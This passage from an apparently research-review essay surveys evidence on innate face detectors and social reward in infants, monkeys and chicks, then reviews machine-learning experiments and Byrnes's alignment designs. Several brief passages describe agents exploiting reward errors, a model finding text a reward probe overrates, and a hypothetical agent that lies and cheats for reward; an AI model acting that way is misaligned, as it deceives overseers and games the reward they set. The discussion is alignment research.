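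The evidence from later in infancy is also uncertain. Rekow, Arya and colleagues (2026) note in *Emergence of Neural Face Selectivity in Infants Younger Than 4 Months Old* that earlier studies of babies under four months had mixed results. In their own study, they showed babies six images a second, with a face as every sixth image, so any brain response that recurred once a second had to come from the difference between faces and other things. They also made the images larger and brighter, since babies this young may have shown no response in earlier studies because their eyesight was too poor to make out the faces.

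The two-process theory has changed since 1991. Simion and Di Giorgio (2015), in *Face perception and processing in early infancy*, report that its supporters later described CONSPEC as a detector that uses only the coarse content of an image and stays active throughout life. A more recent version gives eye contact a central role. In 2015, Johnson, Senju and Tomalski reviewed two decades of evidence from infants, adults and other species, and credited Horn's research on imprinting with inspiring the theory.

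A detector that stays active for life fits Byrnes's view better than Cannell's, because Cannell expects the learned circuit to take over completely. The emphasis on eye contact also fits Byrnes's view, because the social reward circuit he proposes is most active when somebody looks at us. But a detector can guide the eyes throughout life without contributing to reward.

### Monkeys reared without faces

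Babies see faces every day, so it's hard to tell what they would do without that experience. Sugita (2008), in *Face perception in monkeys reared with no exposure to faces*, prevented infant monkeys from seeing any face for 6 to 24 months and then showed them photographs. The monkeys preferred both human and monkey faces, and could tell individual faces of either species apart. Sugita then let them see either human or monkey faces for a month. Afterwards they could easily tell apart faces of the species they had seen, but had great difficulty regaining that ability for the other species.

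This looks like a broad inborn preference that experience narrows, much as a chick with a crude preference for hens can learn to recognise one hen. The sensitive period also seems to have lasted until the monkeys saw faces, even when they had gone many months without them. A sensitive period that ends at a fixed age, like the one in Byrnes's gosling sketch, wouldn't allow this.

Arcaro, Schade and colleagues (2017), in *Seeing faces is necessary for face-patch formation*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They raised three macaques by hand while wearing welders' masks. The monkeys had toys, moving fur-covered surrogate mothers, and people who played with them several times a day. They could hear and smell other monkeys but not see them. The only faces they saw were in pictures shown during experiments, for a small part of at most two hours a week.

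The researchers scanned these monkeys and four others that had grown up normally. In normal macaques, several patches of cortex respond more to faces than to objects, and these become stable by about 200 days of age. In the same places, the deprived monkeys' responses to faces were weak, inconsistent or absent. The rest of their visual cortex seemed normal, with regions for bodies, scenes and hands. The hand regions were on average larger than in the normal monkeys (311 versus 202 cubic millimetres in the area they measured).

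Arcaro and colleagues also tracked where the monkeys looked in 19 pictures that contained both faces and hands. All four normal monkeys looked more at the faces, and all three deprived monkeys looked more at the hands. The researchers concluded that looking at faces isn't innate and that monkeys learn to look at whatever has been important in their lives, which for the deprived monkeys was the gloved hands of their keepers.

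They also dispute Sugita's result. His deprived monkeys looked at faces more than at objects on average, but neither this difference nor their ability to tell faces apart was statistically significant. Both were significant in his normal monkeys. This weakens Sugita's claim considerably, although a non-significant result in a small group of monkeys doesn't show that they had no preference.

The two studies may conflict less than they seem to. Sugita compared faces with objects, while Arcaro and colleagues compared faces with hands in their main measure. A monkey could find faces more interesting than objects but less interesting than hands, which feed it.

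The monkeys' age at testing also matters, because an inborn bias could have been present in the first weeks and faded from lack of use. Arcaro and colleagues didn't show the deprived monkeys any faces until they were at least 90 days old, because earlier tests would have spoiled the deprivation. By that age, human babies' preference for face-like patterns has already changed a good deal, and macaques develop faster than humans. Sugita's monkeys were even older when he tested them, so this explanation would work best if the preference he reported was weak or absent.

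Arcaro and colleagues acknowledge that an inborn bias might need experience to maintain it, but call such a bias weak and hard to distinguish from learning. A weak and temporary bias might be enough for a crude detector that only has to start the learning process. But their experiment doesn't show that such a bias exists, and relying on one requires evidence from younger animals.

The missing face patches in monkeys reared without faces are strong evidence against a face region that develops without experience, though an inborn region could also have been lost through disuse. They don't count against a crude detector that trains the cortex, because it can't do that if the monkey never sees a face. Cannell and Byrnes would both predict that such a monkey won't develop a learned face detector.

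According to *A Whole-Brain Topographic Ontology* (2024), the deprived monkeys never developed face regions as strong as those of normal monkeys, even after living among faces. This could mean that a sensitive period had ended, or that their visual experience still differed in some important way.

Arcaro and colleagues have their own explanation of why face patches normally appear in the same places in every monkey. At birth, the visual cortex already contains an orderly map of the visual field. Some parts respond to the centre of gaze, where vision is sharp, and others to the edges. Monkeys look straight at faces, which repeatedly activates the central parts, so face patches form there. Scenes extend to the edges of vision, so scene regions form in the parts of the map that respond to the edges.

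On this account, an inborn bias in where an animal looks helps determine how much it learns about faces and where in the cortex it learns about them. Genes could then specify a connection to the region likely to represent faces, though this connection still wouldn't distinguish Rita's face from a stranger's.

### Is the detector in the superior colliculus?

Researchers have long suspected that CONSPEC is in the superior colliculus, which steers the eyes and gets some signals directly from the retina. In *Neuronal responses to face-like and facial stimuli in the monkey superior colliculus*, Nguyen, Matsumoto and colleagues (2014) recorded from 605 neurons, 216 of which responded to their pictures. The fastest responses were to a bright oval with three dark blobs. Blurring the pictures made no difference, as one would expect of a detector that uses only coarse information. In *A Prototypical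 Template for Rapid Face Detection*, Le, Le and colleagues (2020) argued that the colliculus contains a template for the basic layout of a face.

These results are suggestive, but the monkeys in the 2014 study had been trained to distinguish the same kinds of pictures the researchers used. Dark blobs on a bright oval also have high contrast, and neurons in the colliculus respond more strongly to conspicuous things whether or not they are faces.

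In *Short-latency preference for faces in the primate superior colliculus*, Yu, Katz and colleagues (2023) dealt with the second problem by matching 150 photographs of faces, bodies, hands, fruit and vegetables, and manufactured objects for contrast, size and fineness of detail. They recorded from 222 neurons in two adult macaques. About 60 milliseconds after a picture appeared, roughly half the neurons responded differently depending on its category, and nearly all of those responded most strongly to faces. Using the neurons' activity, a computer program correctly classified pictures as faces or non-faces 80% of the time. Face regions in the cortex usually take 80 to 100 milliseconds to start responding more to faces, so the colliculus can't be getting this early signal from them.

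The findings so far support Byrnes. But when Yu and colleagues then used a drug to silence part of the lateral geniculate nucleus (LGN), which relays signals from the retina to the visual cortex, the colliculus's neurons almost stopped responding to pictures and showed no preference for faces. This happened even though the colliculus's direct connections from the retina were still intact. The LGN has no known direct connection to the colliculus in primates, so the signals probably go from the LGN to the primary visual cortex (V1, the cortex's first visual processing stage) and then down to the colliculus.

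Katz, Yu and Krauzlis (2026), in *Visual activity in primate superior colliculus requires geniculostriate input*, found that silencing the LGN cut the colliculus's average response to a picture by 98%, from 43.3 to 0.8 spikes a second. Silencing the LGN hadn't disabled the colliculus altogether, because the neurons that fire before an eye movement still did. Moving, flickering and looming patterns, which should suit the direct route from the retina, didn't produce a response either. Silencing V1 had nearly the same effect when the affected part of V1 covered the whole picture, though only one session met that condition.

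In adult macaques, the colliculus doesn't seem to bypass the visual cortex as Byrnes expected. But in *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, he says he isn't certain that these calculations happen in the colliculus, since some or all of them could take place in the neighbouring parabigeminal nucleus. He also warns against taking papers on the subject at face value, because he finds fault with some of their methods.

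The proposal could still hold if newborns use the direct route and adults don't. Katz and colleagues suggest that connections from the retina may matter most while the colliculus is developing, but they are referring to how it forms its map of the visual field, not to face detection. They also point out that monkeys with long-standing damage to V1 regain visual responses in the colliculus, so the balance between the routes can change over time. Some people with damaged visual cortex can detect faces, but this doesn't tell us which route a healthy brain uses, because the balance may have shifted in them too.

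Alternatively, an inborn detector might use V1. Byrnes counts the whole cortex as part of the system that learns from scratch, but V1 has an orderly layout at birth, so genes might be able to specify connections from it. Yu and colleagues built a simple model of V1 from filters that respond to edges of different sizes and orientations. A weighted sum of the filters' outputs could distinguish faces from other objects about 80% of the time, much as the colliculus does. However, the researchers found the weights by training on labelled pictures. An inborn detector would have to get them from the genome, although a cruder set might be good enough.

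The colliculus's preference for faces could also be learned. The macaques in the later study were 13 to 16 years old and had seen faces all their lives, so the visual cortex could have trained the colliculus to respond to faces, rather than the reverse.

Another reason to doubt that this fast signal is CONSPEC is that, in Yu and colleagues' recordings, it distinguished upright faces from inverted ones only 59% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Many newborn experiments make a similar comparison, between an upright face-like pattern and the same pattern upside down. Newborns see simpler patterns for much longer, so the comparison with the recordings isn't exact, but their preference for the upright pattern would be hard to explain with a signal this weak. Yu and colleagues say only that their result could explain newborn face looking if the colliculus has similar properties at birth.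 Recordings from very young monkeys that had never seen a face would show whether it does. Kobylkov and colleagues' recordings from chicks come closer to this test, but the neurons they found were in the forebrain.

### Do infants find faces rewarding?

A baby that looks at faces for a long time doesn't necessarily find them rewarding, just as people stare at car crashes without wanting more of them. The baby may be surprised, or its eyes may go to whatever has the most contrast. The fast response in the colliculus is equally ambiguous, because its most obvious use is to move the eyes.

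Arcaro and colleagues think infants learn to look at faces because faces accompany food, comfort and play, so reward may even come before the preference for faces. This would be ordinary reinforcement learning, as in shard theory, and it explains the deprived monkeys' interest in hands. It doesn't explain as well why babies follow a face within minutes of birth, so Livingstone and her co-authors add the top-heavy bias.

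A baby's willingness to work to see a face is better evidence of reward. In 1992, Gail Walton and colleagues let newborns about a day old control a video display by sucking, and found that they sucked more to see their mother's face than a stranger's. But their mothers had already fed and held them, so the experiment can't separate an inborn reward for faces from one they had just learned.

Gene Sackett's 1966 study of eight monkeys reared alone from birth avoids this problem. The monkeys saw slides of other monkeys and could touch a lever to bring a picture back. They played and called most at pictures of infants and of threatening adults. When they were between about 80 and 120 days old, the threatening pictures began to disturb them, and they rarely touched the lever to see those pictures. No real monkey had ever threatened them, so the change probably came from an inborn reaction that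 matured at that age. This is good evidence that the sight of another animal can be unpleasant without learning what it will do, but weaker evidence about faces, because the pictures showed posture as well as expression.

*Neonatal face-to-face interactions promote later social behaviour in infant rhesus monkeys* reports an experiment in which human caregivers spent extra time looking into some newborn monkeys' eyes and smacking their lips at them, a friendly gesture among macaques. Other monkeys, chosen at random, got only extra handling. At two months, the monkeys in the face-to-face group showed more interest in others. Touch is unlikely to explain the difference, since the other group was handled too, but the monkeys might have enjoyed having somebody respond to them more than seeing a face.

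In Harry Harlow's experiments, infant monkeys became attached to soft artificial mothers, and softness mattered more to them than milk. A crude detector for soft contact could therefore be a source of social reward, and the sight of a face could acquire its value by regularly accompanying that contact. An inborn signal would still be giving value to a learned representation, but the signal would come from touch rather than from a face detector.

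Researchers also disagree about whether social value helps to form face regions. Lindsey Powell and colleagues proposed in 2018 that these regions develop where they do because of their connections with the medial prefrontal cortex, which handles social information. Livingstone and her co-authors reply that macaque face patches are more weakly connected to that area than the surrounding cortex is. They think social experience affects face regions only indirectly, by changing what an infant looks at.

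After about a year without seeing faces, Arcaro and colleagues' three monkeys joined groups of other young monkeys and, according to the researchers, integrated normally. If the pleasure of company depended on a face detector training the brain in infancy, they should have had more trouble. But they had heard and smelled other monkeys throughout that year, and people had played with them every day, so voices, smells or touch could have provided the training instead.

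## Computer models and machine-learning experiments

Programmers can remove one circuit from a model and leave everything else unchanged, which is hard to do in a newborn animal. Several groups have built parts of the proposed mechanism, often for other purposes. Researchers can use these programs to test whether a step can work and how good the crude detector has to be, but not to establish what brains do.

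### Learning to see hands from the things they move

Hands are important to infants but hard for a program to discover, because they vary widely in shape and rarely stand out from their surroundings. Ullman, Harari and Dorfman (2012), in *From simple innate biases to complex visual concepts*, found that general methods for learning about objects didn't pick out hands, even from a large amount of data. They therefore gave their program a crude detector for "mover" events, in which something moves into contact with a stationary thing and changes it, such as a hand picking up a cup.

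The detector divides each video frame into squares of 30 by 30 pixels and checks each square separately, with no information about hands or cups. It fires if a square stays still for two seconds, motion flows in and then out again within a second, and the square then stays still for another two seconds but looks different from before.

The videos, about 65 minutes long in total, showed people moving around and handling objects in front of a fixed camera. The program cut out 2,500 image patches around mover events and treated them as examples of hands, with 2,500 nearby patches as counterexamples. About 65% of the mover patches really contained a hand. At a strict setting, a standard image classifier trained on these labels found only 2% of the hands, but 97% of its detections were correct. Most of the hands it found were grasping something, because those were the ones the mover detector had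 marked.

Two more built-in procedures helped the program find the rest. It tracked each detected hand for up to two seconds, which gave it pictures of the same hand in other positions. It also learned where hands usually are in relation to the face, shoulders and arms. If a hand looked unfamiliar but was in a familiar place, it became a new example for the classifier that used appearance. Familiar-looking hands in new places likewise became examples for the classifier that used body position. Blum and Mitchell's two web-page classifiers labelled examples for each other in much the same way. After three rounds, the program did nearly as well as one trained on labels made by people.

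Ullman and colleagues also tried other cues that might have served as the crude detector. For each cue, they counted how many of the 2,500 highest-ranked patches contained hands. Mover events have no ranking, so for those they used a random 2,500 patches.

| Cue | Patches containing a hand |
|---|---|
| Likely to contain some object | 0.2% |
| Visually conspicuous | 0.5% |
| Typical of images of people | 1.8% |
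| Moving | 16.8% |
| Mover event | 64.7% |

A classifier trained on the moving patches was right 27% of the time at the strict setting, compared with 91% for one trained on mover events from the same videos. A crude detector can therefore be wrong a third of the time and still train an accurate classifier, but the accuracy depends heavily on which cue the detector uses.

Accurate labels weren't enough either. The researchers filmed two adults' hands from near the adults' heads, roughly as an infant sees its own hands. Most of the image patches from this footage contained hands, but the classifier trained on them was right only about 15% of the time when detecting other people's freely moving hands, and less than 5% of the time for hands handling objects. One's own hands look too different from other people's. A crude detector therefore has to fire on examples that resemble what the learner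 will later need to recognise.

Another advantage of training on mover events is that the classifier can't easily reproduce the detector's mistakes, because the detector uses the timing of motion and the classifier uses the appearance of a still image. This is the arrangement recommended in the theory of two views.

The program also used these events to learn to judge where people are looking. People usually look at an object as they reach for it, so the program cut out the person's face at the start of each mover event and labelled it with the direction from the face to the event. To judge a new face, it averaged the directions stored with the ten most similar faces. Its estimates were nearly as accurate as those of two human observers who saw the same cropped faces. The test left out images in which the program found no face or both observers were wrong by more than 30 degrees.

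The program by Ullman and colleagues is the nearest thing to a working chain of learned social concepts, but its hand detector played no part in learning about gaze. Instead, a crude detector of mover events directly taught the program about both hands and gaze. The program also relied on a ready-made face detector and an existing method for relating body parts, so it may have started with more than a newborn has. Ullman and colleagues leave open whether infants are born sensitive to mover events or learn to notice them early.

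Infants may also learn to follow gaze in a simpler way. *Infants Learn to Follow Gaze in Stages* reports that infants' accuracy differed between horizontal and vertical directions, as an earlier robot model had predicted. Theories in which infants follow gaze because they understand other people's intentions don't predict this difference. The result supports the idea that infants learn from simple, well-structured experience, but it doesn't show whether mover events supply that experience.

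The model predicts that if young monkeys often saw a machine moving objects, the parts of their brains that respond to hands might come to respond to the machine as well. Experimenters could test this. The machine would be a wrong target, and the mistake would follow directly from how the crude detector works. The program has no reward, so it recognises hands without any tendency to seek them out.

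### Letter pairs instead of a detector

In *The Ungrounded Alignment Problem*, Pickett, Nain and colleagues (2025) look for a way to build a specific response into a network when the designer doesn't know what form its inputs will take. They mention a beaver, raised by people from infancy, that built a "dam" out of household items although nobody had taught it to. Something in its brain must have connected an inborn drive to objects that no wild beaver meets.

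Their test case is a network that should react to the made-up word "fnord". It receives a stream of about two million images of handwritten letters that spell out text from Wikipedia, one letter per image. The researchers scramble the pixels of every image in the same way so that the network can't use built-in knowledge about shapes. Nobody tells the network which letter an image shows.

The only inborn knowledge is a table of the probability that each letter follows each other letter in English. After a T, for example, the next letter is an H about 14% of the time. Letter frequencies alone would not be enough, because H and L are almost equally common even though H often follows T and L rarely does.

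Training compares two guesses about each image. The network makes one guess from the image itself. The table makes the other, using the network's guess about the previous image. Training favours networks whose two guesses would let someone match each prediction to the right image in a large batch. In symbols, let *e*ᵢⱼ be the probability the network gives to letter *j* for image *i*, and *d*ᵢⱼ the probability that the table gives to that letter. The loss, which training tries to reduce, is the average over all images of

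−log Σⱼ *d*ᵢⱼ · *e*ᵢⱼ / Σₖ *e*ₖⱼ.

The sum over *j* is the chance of finding image *i* by first drawing a letter from the table's prediction and then drawing an image that the network classifies as that letter. Suppose a batch of 1,000 images contains 37 Hs and the network recognises all of them. For an H that follows a T, the chance of picking the right image is 0.14 × 1/37, or about 0.0038, nearly four times the chance of picking it at random. A network that gave the same guess for every image would do no better than random, even though its guesses might match the table's predictions well. A network that confused H with L would do worse after a T, because the table gives L a low probability there.

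This works well for handwriting. In a test in which half of the five-letter sequences were "fnord", the best network classified more than 99% of the sequences correctly. It also named 82% of individual letters correctly, almost the same as when it was trained with correct labels. Networks that used only the frequencies of single letters named about 4% correctly, close to the 3.8% expected by chance.

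The researchers then replaced each letter with photographs from one category, such as apples for A and beds for F. The network still detected "fnord" with about 85% accuracy but could identify only about 23% of individual photographs. The whole word is easier to detect because the detector can add up weak evidence from five images, and most other sequences differ from "fnord" in several places. The same network trained with labels identified only 33% of single photographs, so much of the difficulty comes from using a small network on scrambled pixels.

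The success depends partly on information that an animal might not have, because the detector sets its threshold from the known proportion of trigger words in the test. Training also got stuck often on wrong letter assignments, so the researchers trained 64 networks from different random weights and kept the one with the lowest loss. They didn't need labels to choose it, but a newborn has only one brain and couldn't select among separate training runs in this way.

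The network finds F from the letters that usually come before and after it, without a crude detector that fires when an F appears. This method connects a whole set of concepts to an inborn pattern of relations among them, whereas proxy matching connects one concept to an inborn signal that occurs at the same time. The relational method can work for a concept that has no simple visible cue, the kind that crude detectors have most trouble with. But it can't separate two concepts that have the same relations to everything else, and the relations in the learner's world have to match those in the inborn table.

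The method would also need a more compact way to store those relations. A table for 26 letters has only 676 entries, but one for 30,000 words would have 900 million. At one byte per entry, it would fill nearly all of the one gigabyte that Zador gives as the human genome's maximum capacity. Pickett and colleagues suggest replacing the table with a predictive model, but haven't yet made this work. They also suggest attaching reward to the "fnord" detector, which would make it a learned detector like the one in Byrnes's gosling, but they haven't tried this.

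### Artificial chicks with no inborn detector

If an agent can imprint without a crude detector, perhaps a chick can too. To test whether agents can, researchers at Indiana University have raised artificial animals in virtual copies of the places where real ones grow up.

In *Development of collective behavior in newborn artificial agents*, Lee, Wood and Wood (2021) gave each agent a camera, a body that could move and turn, and a reward for curiosity. Each agent's world model predicted what the agent would see next, and the agent got more reward when the prediction was worse, minus a small penalty for moving. Nothing in the program referred to other agents. Lee and colleagues still expected the agents to take an interest in one another, because other agents would be the least predictable things around.

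Ten agents trained together in a plain white room for a million time steps. The researchers then switched learning off and measured the distance from each agent to its nearest neighbour, divided by the distance expected if the agents were scattered at random. The average was 0.22, so the agents had formed tight groups. In a more realistic landscape with grass and trees it was 0.40, but agents raised alone in that landscape scored 1.19, which means they didn't group at all. Agents also failed to group if the curiosity reward was very weak.

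In another experiment, each agent grew up alone with one moving object. Afterwards, the agent spent more time near that object than near one of a different colour or shape, much as a chick does after imprinting. *Imprinting in autonomous artificial agents using deep reinforcement learning* (2023) reports similar behaviour in agents that grew up together.

*Parallel development of social behavior in biological and artificial fish* (McGraw, Lee and Wood, 2024) extended the work to virtual fish tanks, comparing 20 stages of training with 20 days of growth in real zebrafish. With each of four kinds of curiosity reward, the artificial fish gradually moved closer together and turned towards each other more often, as the real ones did. The artificial fish also came to prefer members of their own group to outsiders. They tended to line up one behind another, probably because they had a single eye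 at the front, while real fish also swim side by side.

A direct comparison between chicks and artificial agents was less encouraging. Pak, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *A newborn embodied Turing test for view-invariant object recognition*, used data from 23 chicks that hatched in darkness and spent their first week with a single virtual object rocking back and forth on a screen. They then trained 312 curiosity-driven agents in a copy of the chicks' chamber.

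| | Chicks | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Time near the object rather than a blank screen | 88% | 59% |
| Individuals that imprinted | 100% | 37% |
| Individuals that recognised the object from new angles | 87% | 5% |

The best of the three types of curiosity averaged 67% on the first measure, and the worst averaged 50%, which is chance. Agents with the same design also varied widely, although they differed only in their random starting weights and what they happened to experience. About a fifth of them preferred an unfamiliar object when it looked more like the original view than the original object did from a new angle.

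Pak and colleagues suspect that the gap comes from memory, decision-making or action, because similar artificial visual systems can learn to recognise objects from new angles in these conditions. A crude detector could also help, since it would draw every agent towards the object from the start and make their experiences more alike. Adding one to the same agents would be a simple test of this idea.

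Even where the agents do imprint, they may not do so for the same reason as chicks. The researchers had to switch learning off, because a curious agent that keeps learning loses interest in an object once it can predict it. Once learning is off, the agent approaches the object out of habit and gets no reward. In Jackson and Bateson's experiment, chicks learned to press a pedal to see a colour they already knew. An agent with learning switched off couldn't learn to do this, and one that was still learning would press for whatever it predicted worst. That fits the chicks' early preference for a new colour, but not their preference for the familiar one after an hour of exposure.

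In Vallortigara and colleagues' experiment, inexperienced chicks preferred the walking hen to the random dots. Curiosity can't easily explain this either, because the random dots should be harder to predict. Chicks therefore seem to have an inborn detector, whether or not they need it to imprint on an artificial object.

In *Solving the origins of knowledge* (International Congress of Infant Studies), Justin Wood describes the agents as blank slates and argues that social behaviour can emerge without inborn social knowledge. The artificial fish support a version of this claim, at least for grouping. But he says a fish stays near its neighbours because this reduces surprise, whereas the artificial fish were rewarded for surprise. His colleague Samantha Wood (2026) now stresses combining general-purpose networks with "structured, domain-optimized bodies", which allows for useful inborn structure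 outside the learning network. A simple detector in the eye or brainstem wouldn't be very different in principle from this kind of structure.

These results suggest that an animal has less need for a crude detector when the intended target is also the most unpredictable thing around it, as is often true for a chick in a bare chamber or a fish in a tank. A child growing up near a busy road, where traffic may be less predictable than a parent, would need something other than unpredictability to make the parent more interesting.

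### Weak language models as teachers

The curious agents have to build a world model and acquire a preference at the same time. Experiments with language models instead start with a student that already has a rich world model, and test how much it can learn from poor labels. Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI started this line of research in 2023 with *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They trained a small model on correct labels for a task, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model on those labels.

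They measured how much of the gap between the small model and a large model trained on correct labels the student closed. If the small model scores 60%, the large model with correct labels scores 80%, and the student scores 70%, the student has closed half the gap. On language tasks, with a GPT-2-level model teaching GPT-4, students could close most of the gap when training also reinforced their own confident answers, even where these differed from the teacher's. Without this reinforcement, they closed less of the gap but still usually outperformed their teachers.

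The result was much weaker for reward models, which predict which of two chatbot replies a person would prefer. Students typically closed only about 10% of the gap and rarely more than 20%. This is discouraging for this proposal, because a person's preference between two replies is closer to social approval than anything in the other tasks. Students may have done worse because the concept is harder to find among their representations, or because the small model's mistakes are easier to copy. Lang and colleagues' later experiment with film reviews also had mixed results.

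The comparison with a newborn also has limits. The large models had already trained on an enormous amount of human writing, in which people name and discuss the concepts the researchers were testing. The small teachers had learned from correct labels, whereas an inborn detector must get its accuracy from evolution.

### Reward that continues without the caregiver

A learned detector also has to keep producing reward when its teacher is gone. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner (2024), in *Value Internalization*, tested this with an agent on a five-by-five grid with a few obstacles and one green square. Moving forward subtracts 0.045 from the agent's reward. A simulated caregiver gives the agent a reward of 0.4 whenever it reaches the green square, but leaves after 6,000 rounds.

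An ordinary reinforcement learner soon stopped going to the green square, since moving now had a cost and no benefit. The researchers gave another agent a second network, which learned to predict the caregiver's reward from the situation and the agent's action. Once the caregiver left, this network's output replaced the missing reward:

reward = movement cost + social reward (caregiver present) or predicted social reward (caregiver absent).

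This agent kept reaching the green square as often as one whose caregiver had stayed. It could also keep learning from its internal reward alone. After early training with one obstacle, it practised with five and did better than an agent that had stopped learning when the caregiver left. Its results weren't significantly different from those of an agent that still received the caregiver's real rewards.

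In another version, the caregiver rewarded the agent when a second character reached the green square, which was possible only if the agent moved a boulder. After the caregiver left, the agent continued to help if it had the internal reward, but stopped if it did not.

These results are relevant to the disagreement with shard theory. The agent without an internal reward lost interest, as shard theory would predict that a person loses interest in a friend who stops smiling, while the agent with one did not. The experiment shows that the two designs behave differently under the same conditions, but not which behavior occurs in people.

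But the internal reward has to be accurate. When the researchers trained the second network on only a twelfth of the data, the agent's internal reward rose after the caregiver left, but it reached the green square less often because it had found loops that the network wrongly rated as rewarding. In the simulations, each doubling of the caregiver's feedback reduced the network's average squared error about tenfold, so a longer childhood would help. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that an agent is ready for independence when the drawbacks of more feedback would outweigh the improvement. This could be one reason a sensitive period lasts as long as it does.

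They also point out that the timing of feedback can change what the agent learns to value. A caregiver might naturally praise the agent as soon as it moves the boulder. Unless the agent can infer what the praise is for, it would learn to value moving boulders.

The program gives the agent the caregiver's reward as an exact number and a signal showing whether the caregiver is present. A child would have to detect praise from a face or tone of voice, and would sometimes get it wrong. The second network also learns directly from a tiny, simple world, so it doesn't have to find an unlabelled concept in an existing world model.

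### Reward from a model's own representations

In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues at the company Goodfire (2026) connected reward to concepts inside Gemma 3, a pretrained language model with 12 billion parameters. Their aim was to reduce the model's false factual claims. They used probes, which are small networks that detect a concept in a larger model's internal activity. A probe serves as a learned detector because it finds the relevant activity without the programmer having to know where it is.

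A stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, checked claims by searching the web and supplied the labels. Some probes learned to find claims in Gemma's text and estimate whether they were false. When a claim looked false, Gemma could keep it, withdraw it or correct it. Other probes scored how well Gemma had withdrawn or corrected the claim, and these scores became the main part of Gemma's reward.

After 360 steps of training, Gemma made 58% fewer false claims when the whole system was running and could choose the best of 32 attempts at each correction. Only 10 of those percentage points came from Gemma making fewer mistakes in the first place. Another 35 came from inserting corrections into the answer as Gemma wrote it, which made the rest of the answer more careful, and 13 came from the corrections themselves. An untrained Gemma with the same probes and inserted corrections made roughly 31% fewer false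 claims, so much of the benefit didn't depend on the reward.

The probes also picked up information that Gemma didn't use when asked directly. Using the probes to choose among 256 attempts at each correction yielded a successful one nearly 15 percentage points more often than using Gemma's scores of its own attempts. Computing the rewards with probes for the first 300 steps cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 for having Gemini check everything.

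Using a probe to read reward from a model's own activity could go wrong if training changes that activity. Prasad and colleagues avoided this by running the trained model's text through a frozen copy of the original Gemma and reading the reward from that copy. When they then ran the reward probes on the trained model itself, the probes still ranked corrections about equally well, although the researchers checked this on only one training run.

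Freezing the copy doesn't stop the trained model from finding text that the probe rates too highly. The researchers saw no sign of this on a large scale, since Gemini also judged more of the corrections successful as training went on, but they say this could change with more training. Such a reading can stay accurate through a limited amount of training, but it may not if the model is pushed harder to score well.

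A frozen copy also deals with Byrnes's worry about wishful thinking, although a brain can't use this solution because it has no spare copy of its cortex. But a frozen copy never learns, so an agent whose world model keeps growing would eventually meet people and situations that the copy represents badly.

Gemini, the probes' teacher, is more capable than Gemma and could look things up. The experiment therefore tests the connection from a learned concept to reward, but not whether a crude detector could have found the concept.

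### The whole chain in one agent

None of these systems both learns a concept from a crude social detector and derives reward from that concept. Ullman's program comes closest to the first step, and Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's agent comes closest to the second. Combining the two steps would create problems that neither has alone.

A few false alarms do little harm in a classifier, because they make up a small share of its answers. But an agent that gets reward from the classifier will look for whatever produces the highest score. If 3% of the detections are false and one of those false alarms is easy to reproduce, the agent may spend most of its time reproducing it, as the undertrained agent did with its loops.

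An agent's behaviour also influences its training data. The earlier example fixed the proportions of cat and dog pictures. Suppose instead that an agent starts out seeing 20% cats, 20% dogs and 60% other things, and that its crude detector fires on 70% of the cats, 35% of the dogs and 15% of the rest. The detector's output correlates slightly better with "cat" (0.44) than with "cat or dog" (0.40), so the agent would learn the intended concept, "cat". But dogs also bring some reward, and they may be easier to approach. If the agent ends up seeing 5% cats, 65% dogs and 30% other things during the sensitive period, the same detector's output correlates slightly better with "cat or dog" (0.22) than with "cat" (0.20), so the agent would learn the broader concept instead.

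## Designs for giving artificial agents the mechanism

Byrnes and Cannell have each described how programmers might build the whole chain, from crude detector to reward, in a single agent, but neither has built one. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes imagines programmers who have a powerful agent that learns the way he thinks brains do. The agent lies and cheats whenever this raises its reward, and the programmers ask what reward function to write instead. He offers his answer as a collection of ideas that badly need scrutiny, and he expects even his favourite plan to fail.

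### Two social rewards

Byrnes would give the agent two rewards modelled on human ones. Sympathy Reward is positive when the agent thinks a friend is feeling pleasure and negative when it thinks the friend is feeling displeasure. The same circuit produces Approval Reward when the friend is thinking about the agent. For example, a man who sees his friend Rita enjoying a film gets Sympathy Reward, but if she is enjoying his company, he gets Approval Reward.

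A powerful agent with only Sympathy Reward could be disastrous. It would treat people's pleasure as a quantity to increase, and might strap everyone to tables and put them on heroin drips. Approval Reward should work against this because it leads to pride. Byrnes's *Reward Function Design* (2025) suggests that people get a faint version of this reward by imagining how they look to someone they admire, and that some may do it 10,000 times a day. They can therefore feel proud of keeping a promise that nobody will ever hear about. Some people even care how a cartoon character would judge them, though they can't scheme to win its approval because it doesn't exist.

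Byrnes would fix the friend-or-enemy signal so that it always indicates a friend, which would leave out the spite that the same circuit produces towards enemies. But he thinks people read others' feelings partly through their own, so an agent that had never felt spite might fail to recognise a spiteful person. He suggests keeping spite at a very low level, including it only during training, or finding another way for the agent to recognise it.

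Programmers would also have to choose how strong each reward should be. Byrnes argues that a very strong Sympathy Reward would override everything else and a very weak one would do nothing, so some strength in between should be useful. That range may still be narrow or hard to find. In a reply to a reader of *Reward Function Design*, he says he wouldn't know how to start guessing the right settings without data, and that tests could mislead because the test environment will differ from the real world.

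### Byrnes's three ingredients

The first ingredient is a set of concepts of human emotion that circuits outside the learned model can read. Programmers could copy the brain by giving the agent human-like emotions of its own and having simple predictors learn which of its representations go with each emotion. Alternatively, the agent could learn about emotions by watching people, perhaps in many YouTube videos, and the programmers could then use interpretability, the direct reading of a network's internals, to find the concepts and label them. Or the programmers could write the concepts into the model by hand, as Byrnes says most evolutionary psychologists believe the genome does.

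Byrnes suspects that the handwritten version makes little sense, because a list of emotions is easy to write but most of the work is in learning how each emotion relates to faces, voices and situations, which the agent would still have to do. He leans towards interpretability instead. Any of these methods would be easier with a detailed model of how human emotions work, but nobody has one, and he doesn't know how to get one soon.

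It may also be hard to tell whether a label is right. Byrnes's *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like model-based RL AGI* (2023) raises the question of how a programmer would know that a pattern of activity stands for human flourishing and not for a person saying the words "human flourishing". The cat and dog example suggests a partial answer, which is to include cases where only one of the two concepts applies, such as a contented person who says nothing and a miserable one who insists that everything is fine. If happy people in the test videos always say they are happy, both concepts match the labels equally well, and more videos of the same kind won't help.

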